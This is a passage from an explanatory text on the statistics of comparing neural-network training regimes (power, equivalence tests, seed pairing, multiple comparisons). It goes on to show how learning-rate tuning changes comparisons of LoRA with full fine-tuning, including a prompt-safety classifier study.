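The formula also squares s, so making training more stable can save more compute than any other step. On the grammar task CoLA, the revised recipe of Mosbach and colleagues cut BERT's standard deviation from 25.6 points to 1.8. The formula then gives about 2,570 runs per regime to detect a two-point gap with the usual recipe, and 13 with the revised one. The 2,570 figure is rough because scores that include many failed runs are far from normally distributed.

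Yes-or-no outcomes also need many runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares an LSTM with a network without memory on tasks in a simulated grid world. It would need 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learn the task, and 369 to detect a 5-point difference. Its three pilot seeds could have supported only a gap of about 20 points or more. Showing that unfrozen networks fail to train more often than frozen ones would take seed counts of the same order.

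### Why the formula is too optimistic for small n

The factor 1.96 assumes that s is known exactly. With few runs, a t-test uses a larger multiplier, such as 2.78 for three runs per regime, so it needs more runs than the formula gives.

| True difference, in standard deviations | Runs per regime by the formula | Runs per regime for 80% power with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
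| 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 |

The correction is negligible above about 15 runs, but with four runs per regime and a gap of two standard deviations, the power is about 65% rather than 80%.

A bigger problem is that s usually comes from a small pilot. With three pilot runs, there is a 22% chance that s is at most half the true standard deviation, in which case the formula gives at most a quarter of the runs needed.

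Researchers can also calculate power after an experiment to find out what difference it could have detected. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) did this for a comparison with five seeds per method in its noisiest environment. It rescaled the observed scores, resampled them and made one method's scores 1.5 times as large. The test detected this difference in 33% of simulated experiments with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. The simulation resamples only the five observed scores per method, so it leaves out any rarer failures that did not occur in those runs.

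### Why "no significant difference" does not show a tie

Suppose freezing truly lowers the score by two points, the standard deviation is also two points, and each regime has three runs. A t-test then misses the difference about five times out of six. A researcher who took every nonsignificant result to mean that freezing does no harm would usually be wrong, and more often with fewer runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that compressing a model loses almost no accuracy. It committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as equivalence.

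An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes an equivalence margin m, then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level:

- The first test has to reject the hypothesis that the frozen network is worse by m or more.
- The second test has to reject the hypothesis that it is better by m or more.

If both tests succeed, the regimes count as practically equal. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% because each test has a 5% significance level at one end.

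Rothermel and colleagues described their two unfrozen networks as tied on two tasks, and we can apply the rule to both. On CIFAR-10, the 90% interval for the pretrained network's lead runs from about −0.6 to 0.4 points, which is inside a one-point margin. On ListOps it runs from −3.9 to 1.3, so the networks would count as equivalent only with a margin of about four points. Nobody fixed a margin before those experiments, so these results illustrate the rule but don't establish equivalence.

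Many claims about freezing require just one of the two tests. A developer who wants to save storage only needs to know that the frozen network isn't worse by m or more. Testing this non-inferiority claim takes about 12.4 × s²/m² runs per regime for 80% power if the regimes are truly equal.

Knopov and Shvai recommend setting the equivalence margin at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. The choice matters because a difference can be statistically clear and still fall inside the margin. They compared two learning rates for fine-tuning BERT, using 25 copies of the network pretrained with different seeds. On MNLI, a large sentence-pair task, the scores differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The interval excludes zero, but the two rates are equivalent under a one-point margin. On the small task RTE, the scores differed by almost ten points.

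### Runs needed to certify equivalence

For 80% power when the two regimes are exactly equal, the equivalence test needs about

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² s² / m²

runs per regime, or 17.1 × s²/m². So certifying equality within one point takes slightly more runs than detecting a one-point difference.

Knopov and Shvai developed their version of this formula, with a correction for small n, after an experiment with too few runs to show equivalence reliably. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The models' scores for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.702 and 0.708. The equivalence margin was 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. In a simulation of two equal methods, based on the spread of those four runs, two runs per method showed equivalence only about 3% of the time. Reaching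 80% took 12 runs per method.

If the true difference between the methods were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and reaching 80% power would take about 42 runs. All of these counts are rough because they rely on a spread estimated from only four runs. Across the approximate 95% interval for that spread, the number of runs needed ranges from four into the thousands.

The spread also differs greatly between tasks. Across the 25 copies of BERT, the standard deviation was 0.2 points on MNLI and 6.1 on RTE. Showing that two methods score within one point of each other on RTE would take 636 runs per method, and even a five-point margin would take 27. Researchers often use RTE to compare frozen methods with full fine-tuning, but its spread is too large to support a claim that they match closely.

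Knopov and Shvai tested how well pilot runs work for choosing a sample size, using 1,000 small image networks that differed only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs for each of two groups, put its standard deviation into the sample-size formula, and then drew fresh runs for an equivalence test. They aimed for 80% power but got only 66% at one margin and 60% at a tighter one. Replacing the pilot's variance with the upper end of its one-sided 80% confidence interval, which is about 1.7 times the variance for a pilot of this size, raised power to 80% and 78%. The average total rose from 34 to 50 runs at the first margin and from 77 to 121 at the second.

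Rare failed runs can make an equivalence test pass when it shouldn't. Suppose an unfrozen network normally matches the frozen one but fails in 10% of runs, where it scores 30 points lower. Its true mean is three points lower, but five unfrozen runs include no failure 59% of the time, and the test may then show equivalence within one point.

### Pairing runs by seed

If both regimes use the same seeds, the researcher can calculate the difference for each seed and average the differences. When the two regimes' scores have a correlation of ρ across seeds and the same standard deviation, the standard error of this average is

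s√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

Pairing runs by seed halves the number of runs needed when the correlation between paired results is 0.5. Sharma (2025) explains in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* that pairing does not improve the estimate's precision when the correlation is zero and reduces it when the correlation is negative.

Sharma trained tax policies in a simulated economy, with and without a basic income, on the same 22 seeds. The correlations between runs sharing a seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one training goal, the estimated effect on a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when runs were paired by seed and −0.097 to 0.018 when they were not, so only the paired analysis showed an effect. Sharma suggests that a given seed tends to lead to the same kind of tax system whether or not the basic income is available.

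Frozen and unfrozen runs can share the order of the examples, the starting values of the new output layer and any random changes to the images. They can also share the data split if the researcher draws a new one for each seed. Giving both runs the same seed number doesn't guarantee that they share any of these. LoRA, for example, draws random values for its added matrices, so later draws from the same random number generator will differ from those in the full fine-tuning run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends generating the shared randomness once and giving each method a separate generator for its own choices. For LoRA, that means one generator for the data order, one for the output layer and one for the added matrices.

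Even then, the scores may not be correlated. In six of Knopov and Shvai's comparisons, same-seed correlations ranged from −0.51 to 0.80, and four were negative. For two optimizers on small image networks, the correlation was −0.23. At that correlation, a new paired experiment would need 18 pairs, or 36 runs, to certify equivalence within one point, compared with 28 independent runs. These correlations are imprecise because each comes from only 5 to 25 pairs. None of the comparisons was between a frozen and an unfrozen network, so they do not show whether pairing would help there.

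Pairing also has a drawback when n is small, because the researcher estimates the spread from n differences instead of 2n scores. With three seeds, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 2.78 to 4.30, and pairing typically narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired scores is above about 0.58. With 15 seeds, a correlation above 0.09 is enough.

### What three pairs can prove

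A sign test counts how many pairs each regime wins. If two regimes are equally good, one or the other wins all three pairs a quarter of the time, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value with three pairs is 0.25. This minimum is the same whether the winning margin is a tenth of a point or 20 points. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) reports it alongside its three-seed comparisons.

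The sign-flip test also uses the size of the differences. It reverses their signs in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight combinations, and reversing all three signs always gives an equally extreme total, so the minimum p-value is again 2/8, or 0.25. The minimum is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six.

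A paired t-test can give a much smaller p-value. If the unfrozen network leads by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points, the p-value is 0.003. But the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which three values can't confirm. The sign-flip test has a weaker requirement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that independent differences must be distributed symmetrically around zero when there is no effect, and that equal means are not enough.

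Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposed a cautious rule for small gains. A researcher trains both methods on the same seeds and claims an improvement only if a bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. Du tried the rule with three seeds on two versions of CIFAR-10 and a set of news articles. No comparison met both conditions, although an ordinary unpaired t-test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 on the news articles.

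Du presents this as protection against exaggerated claims, but with three seeds, no improvement of any size could have satisfied the rule. The t-test's low p-values may have reflected real improvements, since Du chose changes that were expected to help. In the two cases meant to have no improvement, Du compared identical networks on identical seeds. The differences were exactly zero, so these cases don't show how often either test produces a false positive.

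Du expects pairing to reduce noise because both methods do better on easy data splits, but the experiments used one fixed split. Du says the rule can detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but an exact sign-flip test needs at least six to get a p-value below 0.05.

### Other summaries of the same runs

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that method A beats method B in a single run. They calculate the share of paired runs that A wins, with a bootstrap interval. They call A better if the whole interval is above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between the mean scores.

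In simulations with 50 data splits, this rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful differences. A rule based on average scores missed about 90%, but it required the averages to differ by two standard deviations of a single run, a threshold based on typical published improvements. It was therefore bound to miss gaps between one and two standard deviations, however many runs it averaged. The simulations are evidence against that threshold, not against comparing means with a confidence interval.

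The probability of winning is useful to someone who will train only once, but it does not measure how much the choice matters. A regime wins 76% of the time whether it leads by two points with a standard deviation of two points or by 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for results on several tasks. This measure pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The paper estimates its uncertainty by resampling the runs separately within each task. This gives more usable intervals than a bootstrap on a single task with few runs, but the paper notes that the intervals are still too narrow with three runs per task.

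The interquartile mean can hide failures that matter when comparing frozen and unfrozen networks. Suppose an unfrozen network has four runs on each of five tasks, and every run scores 80 on four of the tasks and 30 on the fifth. The ordinary mean is 70 and the interquartile mean is 80. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) supplements the interquartile mean with a performance profile, a curve showing the share of runs that score above each level. In this example, the curve would show that a fifth of the runs scored only 30.

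### Several tasks at once

Researchers can also rank the regimes on each task. The usual tests of these rankings treat each task as one observation, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that most papers use only three to five tasks, which gives the tests very little power. Omi and colleagues found that different subsets of their 114 datasets could give conflicting rankings, even when the subsets were as large as established benchmarks.

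Testing each task separately creates a different problem. With seven tasks, the number Lu and colleagues used, seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of finding at least one false difference (1 − 0.95⁷). There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni's method divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.0071.
- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5%/7, the next with 5%/6 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's method and finds at least as many differences.
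- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared, which is a looser standard.

Bonferroni's correction for seven tasks raises the number of runs needed to detect a given difference by about 60%, and a sign-flip test then needs at least nine pairs per task.

To claim that freezing does not hurt performance on any of the seven tasks, every equivalence test has to succeed. The claim therefore needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it is harder to establish. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all seven succeed only 21% of the time, even when frozen and unfrozen networks perform equally well.

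### A complete plan

Suppose a researcher compares a frozen and an unfrozen network on one task. They try eight learning rates for each network, from 0.000003 to 0.01 in steps of about a factor of three, with three seeds per rate, for a total of 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 tuning runs. They choose each network's rate on validation data, then train each network with 15 fresh seeds and score those 30 runs on test data. If a frozen run takes one hour and an unfrozen run three, tuning takes 96 hours and the final runs take 60.

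The table shows, in accuracy points, what difference or equivalence the final runs can establish. The first standard deviation is typical of a stable task, and the second is close to BERT's on RTE.

| | Standard deviation of 1 point | Standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference with 80% power, independent seeds | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| The same, paired seeds with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
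| Smallest equivalence margin with 80% power, independent seeds and equal regimes | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Typical 95% margin of error, independent seeds | ±0.7 | ±3.7 |

The plan is sufficient to answer most practical questions on the stable task, but it can detect only large effects on the unstable one. Tuning is also unreliable on the unstable task. If one learning rate is truly three points better than another, comparing their averages over three seeds ranks them correctly only about 77% of the time. The researcher should first look for a more stable training recipe and apply it to both regimes.

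When compute is limited, the best runs to cut are extra seeds for learning rates that are clearly poor. The researcher can run all eight rates with one seed in each regime, then add two more seeds for only the best three. This takes 28 tuning runs instead of 48, and 56 hours instead of 96. A single failed run can eliminate a good rate, so a rate that fails next to a promising one is worth repeating with a second seed.

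The next option is to accept a less precise result. With ten final seeds per regime, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 1.3 standard deviations, and with six it is 1.8. Running more frozen seeds and fewer unfrozen ones hardly helps, since 21 frozen and 13 unfrozen runs in the same 60 hours would reduce the standard error by only about 3%. Dropping a secondary task saves more compute time and leaves the main comparison intact.

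Some savings would make the comparison unfair, such as narrowing the search range for only one regime or counting the tuning runs among the final ones. The researcher should fix the number of final seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the difference becomes significant raises the false positive rate above 5%.

A paper that follows this plan should report:

- the learning rates, seeds and compute used to tune each regime, and the rate chosen for each
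- the test score of every final run, including failed ones
- the difference between the means, with a 95% interval, or a 90% interval for an equivalence claim
- the equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether the researcher fixed it before seeing the results
- whether the regimes shared seeds, what the shared seeds controlled and how strongly the scores were correlated
- every task and comparison tried, and any correction for testing several

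*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* adds that researchers should never exclude a run because of its score. If excluding runs for other reasons noticeably changes the result, they should report the result both with and without those runs.

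## LoRA against full fine-tuning under equal tuning

LoRA is one of the most popular ways to fine-tune a large language model without updating its pretrained weights. Researchers have disagreed since its introduction in 2021 about whether it is less accurate than full fine-tuning. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 searched for a good learning rate for each method and usually found only a small gap, which closed in one study.

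### The update and its scaling factor

LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. The full formula also scales that product:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, α is a number the developer chooses, and α/r is the scaling factor. With the common setting α = 32, the factor is 2 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 64. Training changes only A and B, so LoRA is partly frozen, like the setup Lu and colleagues used on GPT-2. After training, the developer can add the scaled product to W and get an ordinary network in which every adapted matrix has changed.

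*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) explains why the factor contains 1/r. BA is a sum of r products, each a column of B times a row of A. On the first training step, each product changes by the same amount on average. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the first change to W′ does not depend on the rank. In the paper's experiments, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

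### Why LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate

LoRA starts B at zero and A at small random values. Take the single-weight example again, with a scaling factor s, so that w becomes w + sba. Let s = 1, a = 0.1 and b = 0. Adam's first step moves each trained weight by about the learning rate η, so full fine-tuning moves w by about η. LoRA moves b by about η, which changes w + sba by only about 0.1η, so it needs about ten times the learning rate to change the network as fast. As b grows, changes to a also affect w + sba, and the same learning rate has a larger effect, so short runs should need a higher rate than long ones.

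The ratio of ten in this example comes from choosing a = 0.1. Thinking Machines tried a range of learning rates on 14 language models and estimated that LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. Preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps. The company also tried to derive the ratio and got the network's width divided by 2α. With α = 32, that is 16 for a width of 1,024 and 64 for a width of 4,096, but the measured ratio did not grow with the model. Thinking Machines says it has no adequate explanation.

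The ratio also depends on how the developer sets up LoRA. Suppose the developer starts A at a tenth of its usual size, cuts the learning rate to a tenth and multiplies α by 100. In the one-weight version, a and b are then always a tenth of what they would have been and s is 100 times as large, so the product sba is unchanged. Apart from the effect of the small constant ε in Adam, training proceeds as before, but at the learning rate that suits full fine-tuning.

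Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, found another set-up in which LoRA and full fine-tuning have nearly the same best learning rate. They started B at random values and A at zero, with a scaling factor of 1. Their theory predicts that, with these settings, both methods' best rates fall in the same way as the network gets wider. In their experiments, the two rates roughly matched on most models, although full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large worked best at a slightly lower rate. The theory assumes a simplified version of Adam and only one trained layer, and it does not guarantee that the two rates will match.

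A tenfold ratio is therefore only a starting point for a search. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used the usual starting values and α = 32, and found a typical ratio of about 33. They tried learning rates about a factor of three apart, so the true ratio could be much closer to ten. Most of their runs were also short. At the batch sizes they used for both regimes, one pass through 5,000 examples takes 78 or 313 steps.

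### Earlier findings and conditions for parity

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning. In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues found that adapters of rank 1 to 8 on the attention matrices matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3. In 2023, Ding and colleagues tested T5-base, a much smaller network, on more than 100 tasks and found that LoRA scored an average of 1.96 points lower than full fine-tuning.

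Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. They trained on about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one set of experiments and about 20 billion tokens of ordinary text in another. With Llama-2-7B, LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning in both, and rank 256 closed the gap only for the prompt-response pairs. The change that full fine-tuning made to the weights had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. Their best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times their best for full fine-tuning, and other researchers adopted that ratio as a convention.

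Thinking Machines then investigated when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. Its researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, tried several learning rates for each setup, and measured the loss. They found that LoRA learned as efficiently as full fine-tuning under two conditions.

The first is that the developer applies LoRA to all the layers, especially the feedforward ones, which hold most of the weights. Attention-only LoRA did worse even with about the same number of trained weights. For example, rank 256 on the attention layers (0.25 billion weights) performed worse than rank 128 on the feedforward layers (0.24 billion).

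The second is that the adapter has enough capacity for the data. Low-rank adapters followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for good answers, needs much less capacity, and even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning there. Thinking Machines offers a rough calculation to explain this. If each attempt at a problem gives the network about one bit of information, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with eight billion weights has three million trained weights.

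Even with both conditions met, large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The company also compared loss curves without setting a margin, so its evidence for parity is less precise than an equivalence test. On a model with one billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other. The company suggests that this may be random variation, which it could have tested by repeating the runs with different seeds.

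### Gains from improved versions of LoRA

Evidence that LoRA could trail full fine-tuning encouraged researchers to design improved versions, and they often reported large gains. The DoRA paper, for example, reported a 37.2% improvement on commonsense reasoning. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 papers on such methods and found that 46 reported results from a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

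Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine of its variants on language models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. They tried up to 16 learning rates per method and averaged three runs for each result on the smaller models. On mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. On larger models, they tested only four of the variants, and the gaps between the best scores ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points.

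One variant, PiSSA, initializes A and B using the largest components of W instead of zeros and small random values. The table shows its accuracy on mathematics problems with Gemma-3-1B, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
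| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best for each | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 0.0002 for both methods could report a three-point gain for PiSSA, though nearly all of it comes from the choice of learning rate. Tuning the batch size instead would not have fixed this. With PiSSA's learning rate fixed at 0.00002, the best accuracy across three batch sizes was 16.1%. Tuning the learning rate gave about 20.6% at each of those batch sizes.

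Lee and colleagues link the different best rates to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which sets the stability limit for plain gradient descent. If the best rate is a constant fraction of that limit, ten times the curvature should mean a tenth of the rate. This fits the one-weight version of LoRA, where a larger starting value of a means higher curvature for b. They measured the eigenvalue for the trained matrices at the start of training, one layer at a time. These are the results for the attention layers' query matrices in Qwen3-0.6B:

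| Variant | Largest eigenvalue, compared with plain LoRA | Best learning rate, compared with plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA and LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18.2 times lower |

Higher curvature goes with a lower best learning rate, as the theory predicts, but the two are not proportional for every variant. The eigenvalue can therefore help a researcher decide where to center a search, but the researcher still has to run it.

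He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, and results were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. LoRA-One, a variant Lee and colleagues mention, may be an exception, since its inventors reported a lead of about 2% after thorough learning-rate sweeps.

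Comparisons between LoRA ranks have the same weakness. Nief and colleagues found that a trait, such as a liking for cats, passed most strongly from one language model to another at medium ranks. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduced this pattern when all ranks shared one learning rate. When each rank had its own learning rate, the trait passed most strongly at the lowest ranks.

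Lee and colleagues compared versions of LoRA with each other but not with full fine-tuning. Their results show that untuned learning rates can create false differences between training methods, but they don't show whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

### A matched comparison on prompt safety

Alderete and colleagues at Fiddler AI tested this directly in October 2026. They trained small language models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Their main test used the Ettin encoder, which reads a whole prompt at once, with a new output layer for the classification. Full fine-tuning trained all 396 million weights. LoRA, applied at rank 16 to every linear layer, trained 8.1 million weights plus the output layer.

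The researchers trained the LoRA and full fine-tuning models for one epoch on the same 29,095 prompts, using the same 15 seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts, over 1,709 test prompts. They set an equivalence margin of two points before any runs. They used learning rates of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, following Biderman and colleagues' convention of a tenfold difference.

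At those rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a lead of 2.06 points (90% interval 1.17 to 2.95). Full fine-tuning was therefore ahead, but the test could not establish whether its lead was larger or smaller than the margin. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run, so a few bad runs do not explain the gap.

The researchers then tried six learning rates for each regime, from one-eighth to five times the conventional rate. They trained with five seeds at each rate and scored the models on separate validation data.

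| Rate, relative to the conventional one | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| 1/4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| 1/2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 83.2 |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best at a quarter of their conventional learning rates, so the tenfold ratio between the rates was right but both rates were too high. Using the conventional rate lowered LoRA's score by about 3.4 points from its best, compared with 0.2 points for full fine-tuning.

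Alderete and colleagues repeated the main test at the selected rates, again with 15 seeds.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rates | 82.57 | 84.63 | +2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Selected rates | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 |

The second interval is inside the two-point margin, so the regimes count as equivalent, as they would with a one-point margin. LoRA's small lead is not clear evidence that it is better, because the interval reaches zero.

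LoRA gained 1.88 points from the new learning rate, and its standard deviation between seeds fell from 1.99 points to 0.65. Much of LoRA's seemingly random variation therefore came from the high learning rate. Full fine-tuning lost 0.56 points, which accounts for almost a quarter of the change in the gap. Its top three validation scores were within 0.2 points of each other, so the search could easily pick a slightly worse rate, and the test results suggest that it did.

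To check whether this loss decided the outcome, we can compare LoRA at its selected rate with full fine-tuning at its conventional rate. Full fine-tuning then leads by 0.18 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.15 to 0.51. This comparison is biased toward full fine-tuning, because we chose its rate by test score, but the two still count as equivalent.

The researchers had first searched LoRA's learning rates on the test data, where the three lowest rates beat the original result by 1.04 to 1.34 points. But they calculated that picking the best of five equally good rates could raise the score by 1.03 points through luck alone. A direct calculation gives the same figure, since the expected maximum of five draws is 1.16 standard errors above the mean and, with five seeds per rate, 1.16 × 1.99 / √5 = 1.03. The researchers therefore treated this search as exploratory and chose the rates on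 validation data. The 1.88-point gain in the final test suggests that most of the earlier improvement was real, which the first search could not have shown.

### How far the equivalence extends

The equivalence result covers one classification task, one network and one LoRA rank. With many more examples or a harder task, a rank-16 adapter might run out of capacity, as in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues and by Thinking Machines.

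The comparison of tuned networks also covers only test prompts from the same collection as the training data. At the conventional rates, the fully fine-tuned encoder beat LoRA by 5.8 points on a separate collection of prompts, many of them designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Alderete and colleagues do not report how the tuned networks compare on that separate collection.

The researchers did not run the matched search on the Ettin decoder, a sister network that reads text from left to right and can write its own answers. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning led LoRA there by 2.75 points with an output layer and by 2.65 points when the network wrote its verdict as a word. The second lead may also be largely a tuning error. LoRA gained 1.67 points when the researchers halved its learning rate, which would leave a gap of about one point if tuning did not improve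 full fine-tuning too. This comparison used test data, and the 95% interval for LoRA's gain ran from 0.13 to 3.21 points.

The untuned decoder also makes another of the paper's findings harder to interpret. Training LoRA to write a reason after each verdict raised its accuracy by 4.0 points and closed its gap with full fine-tuning. But the gain over the verdict-only network trained at half the learning rate was only 2.33 points, so part of the benefit attributed to the reasons may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

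Two details could explain why the conventional rate harmed LoRA so much. Alderete and colleagues divided α by √r instead of r, giving a scaling factor of 64/√16 = 16. According to He and colleagues, the paper that supplied the tenfold convention recommends α = 2r, which gives a factor of 2. At the same rank and learning rate, LoRA's first updates were therefore eight times as large as under that recommendation. Alderete and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant throughout training. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA did worse with a constant rate than with a gradually falling one when the rate was high, and slightly better when it was low. With a falling rate or a smaller scaling factor, the original gap might have been narrower even without a search.

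### Where full fine-tuning keeps a lead after tuning

Full fine-tuning can still outperform LoRA when the learning rates for both are tuned. In a 2022 comparison by Chen, Liu and colleagues that tuned both methods, full fine-tuning scored 0.7 points higher than LoRA on language tasks with large training sets.

O'Neill and colleagues provide the most consistent evidence. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine language models, four sets of business data and two batch sizes, for 72 comparisons. They tried five learning rates for LoRA, at rank 64, and four for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had a validation loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 comparisons. The comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be chance. LoRA's extra learning rate should, if anything, have helped it.

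Full fine-tuning's lead was very small. LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model. At fixed default learning rates, the average gap in loss fell from 0.008 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. A gap of 0.003 means that the fully fine-tuned model gave the correct next token a probability about 0.3% higher, in relative terms. But when an automated judge scored the two 8-billion-weight models' answers on their tasks, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

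Full training has a clearer lead over LoRA in small image networks. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) compared LoRA with training the same matrices directly. Separate learning rates narrowed the gap but did not close it. At rank 128, LoRA had a higher loss on nine of ten new seeds, and an equivalence test did not show the two methods to be equivalent. The main analysis used test data to choose the learning rates, which could have affected the size of the gap, though the new seeds remove the effect of lucky training runs.

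LoRA also trailed full fine-tuning in every seed on one of these networks when its rank equaled the network's width or was three times the width. At these ranks, BA can represent any change to the matrix, so limited capacity can't explain the gap. Training two multiplied matrices seems to find worse weights than training one matrix directly. Thinking Machines gives the same explanation for LoRA's trouble with large batches.

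### Which regime a poor learning rate penalizes

In the GPT-2 comparison, the shared learning rate was too high for the unfrozen network, which made freezing look better than it was. In the prompt-safety comparison, each regime had its own usual rate, which made full fine-tuning look better than it was. A reader can reproduce both mistakes from the researchers' validation scores, because the researchers tried both regimes at 0.0001.

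| Choice of learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 for both | 86.2 | 83.2 | −3.0 |
| Conventional: 0.0002 for LoRA, 0.00002 for full | 83.6 | 86.6 | +3.0 |
| Best: 0.00005 for LoRA, 0.000005 for full | 86.9 | 86.8 | −0.1 |

With the same network, data and seeds, LoRA wins by three points, loses by three points or ties, depending only on the learning rates.

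A researcher can't reliably predict whether a poor learning rate will hurt LoRA or full fine-tuning more. High rates hurt full fine-tuning less than LoRA in the prompt-safety search, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA had the wider range of good rates in reinforcement learning. O'Neill and colleagues at first set the rate too high for full fine-tuning of a model with 80 billion weights. When they lowered the rate from 0.0001 to 0.00004, the loss from full fine-tuning came within 0.003 of LoRA's.
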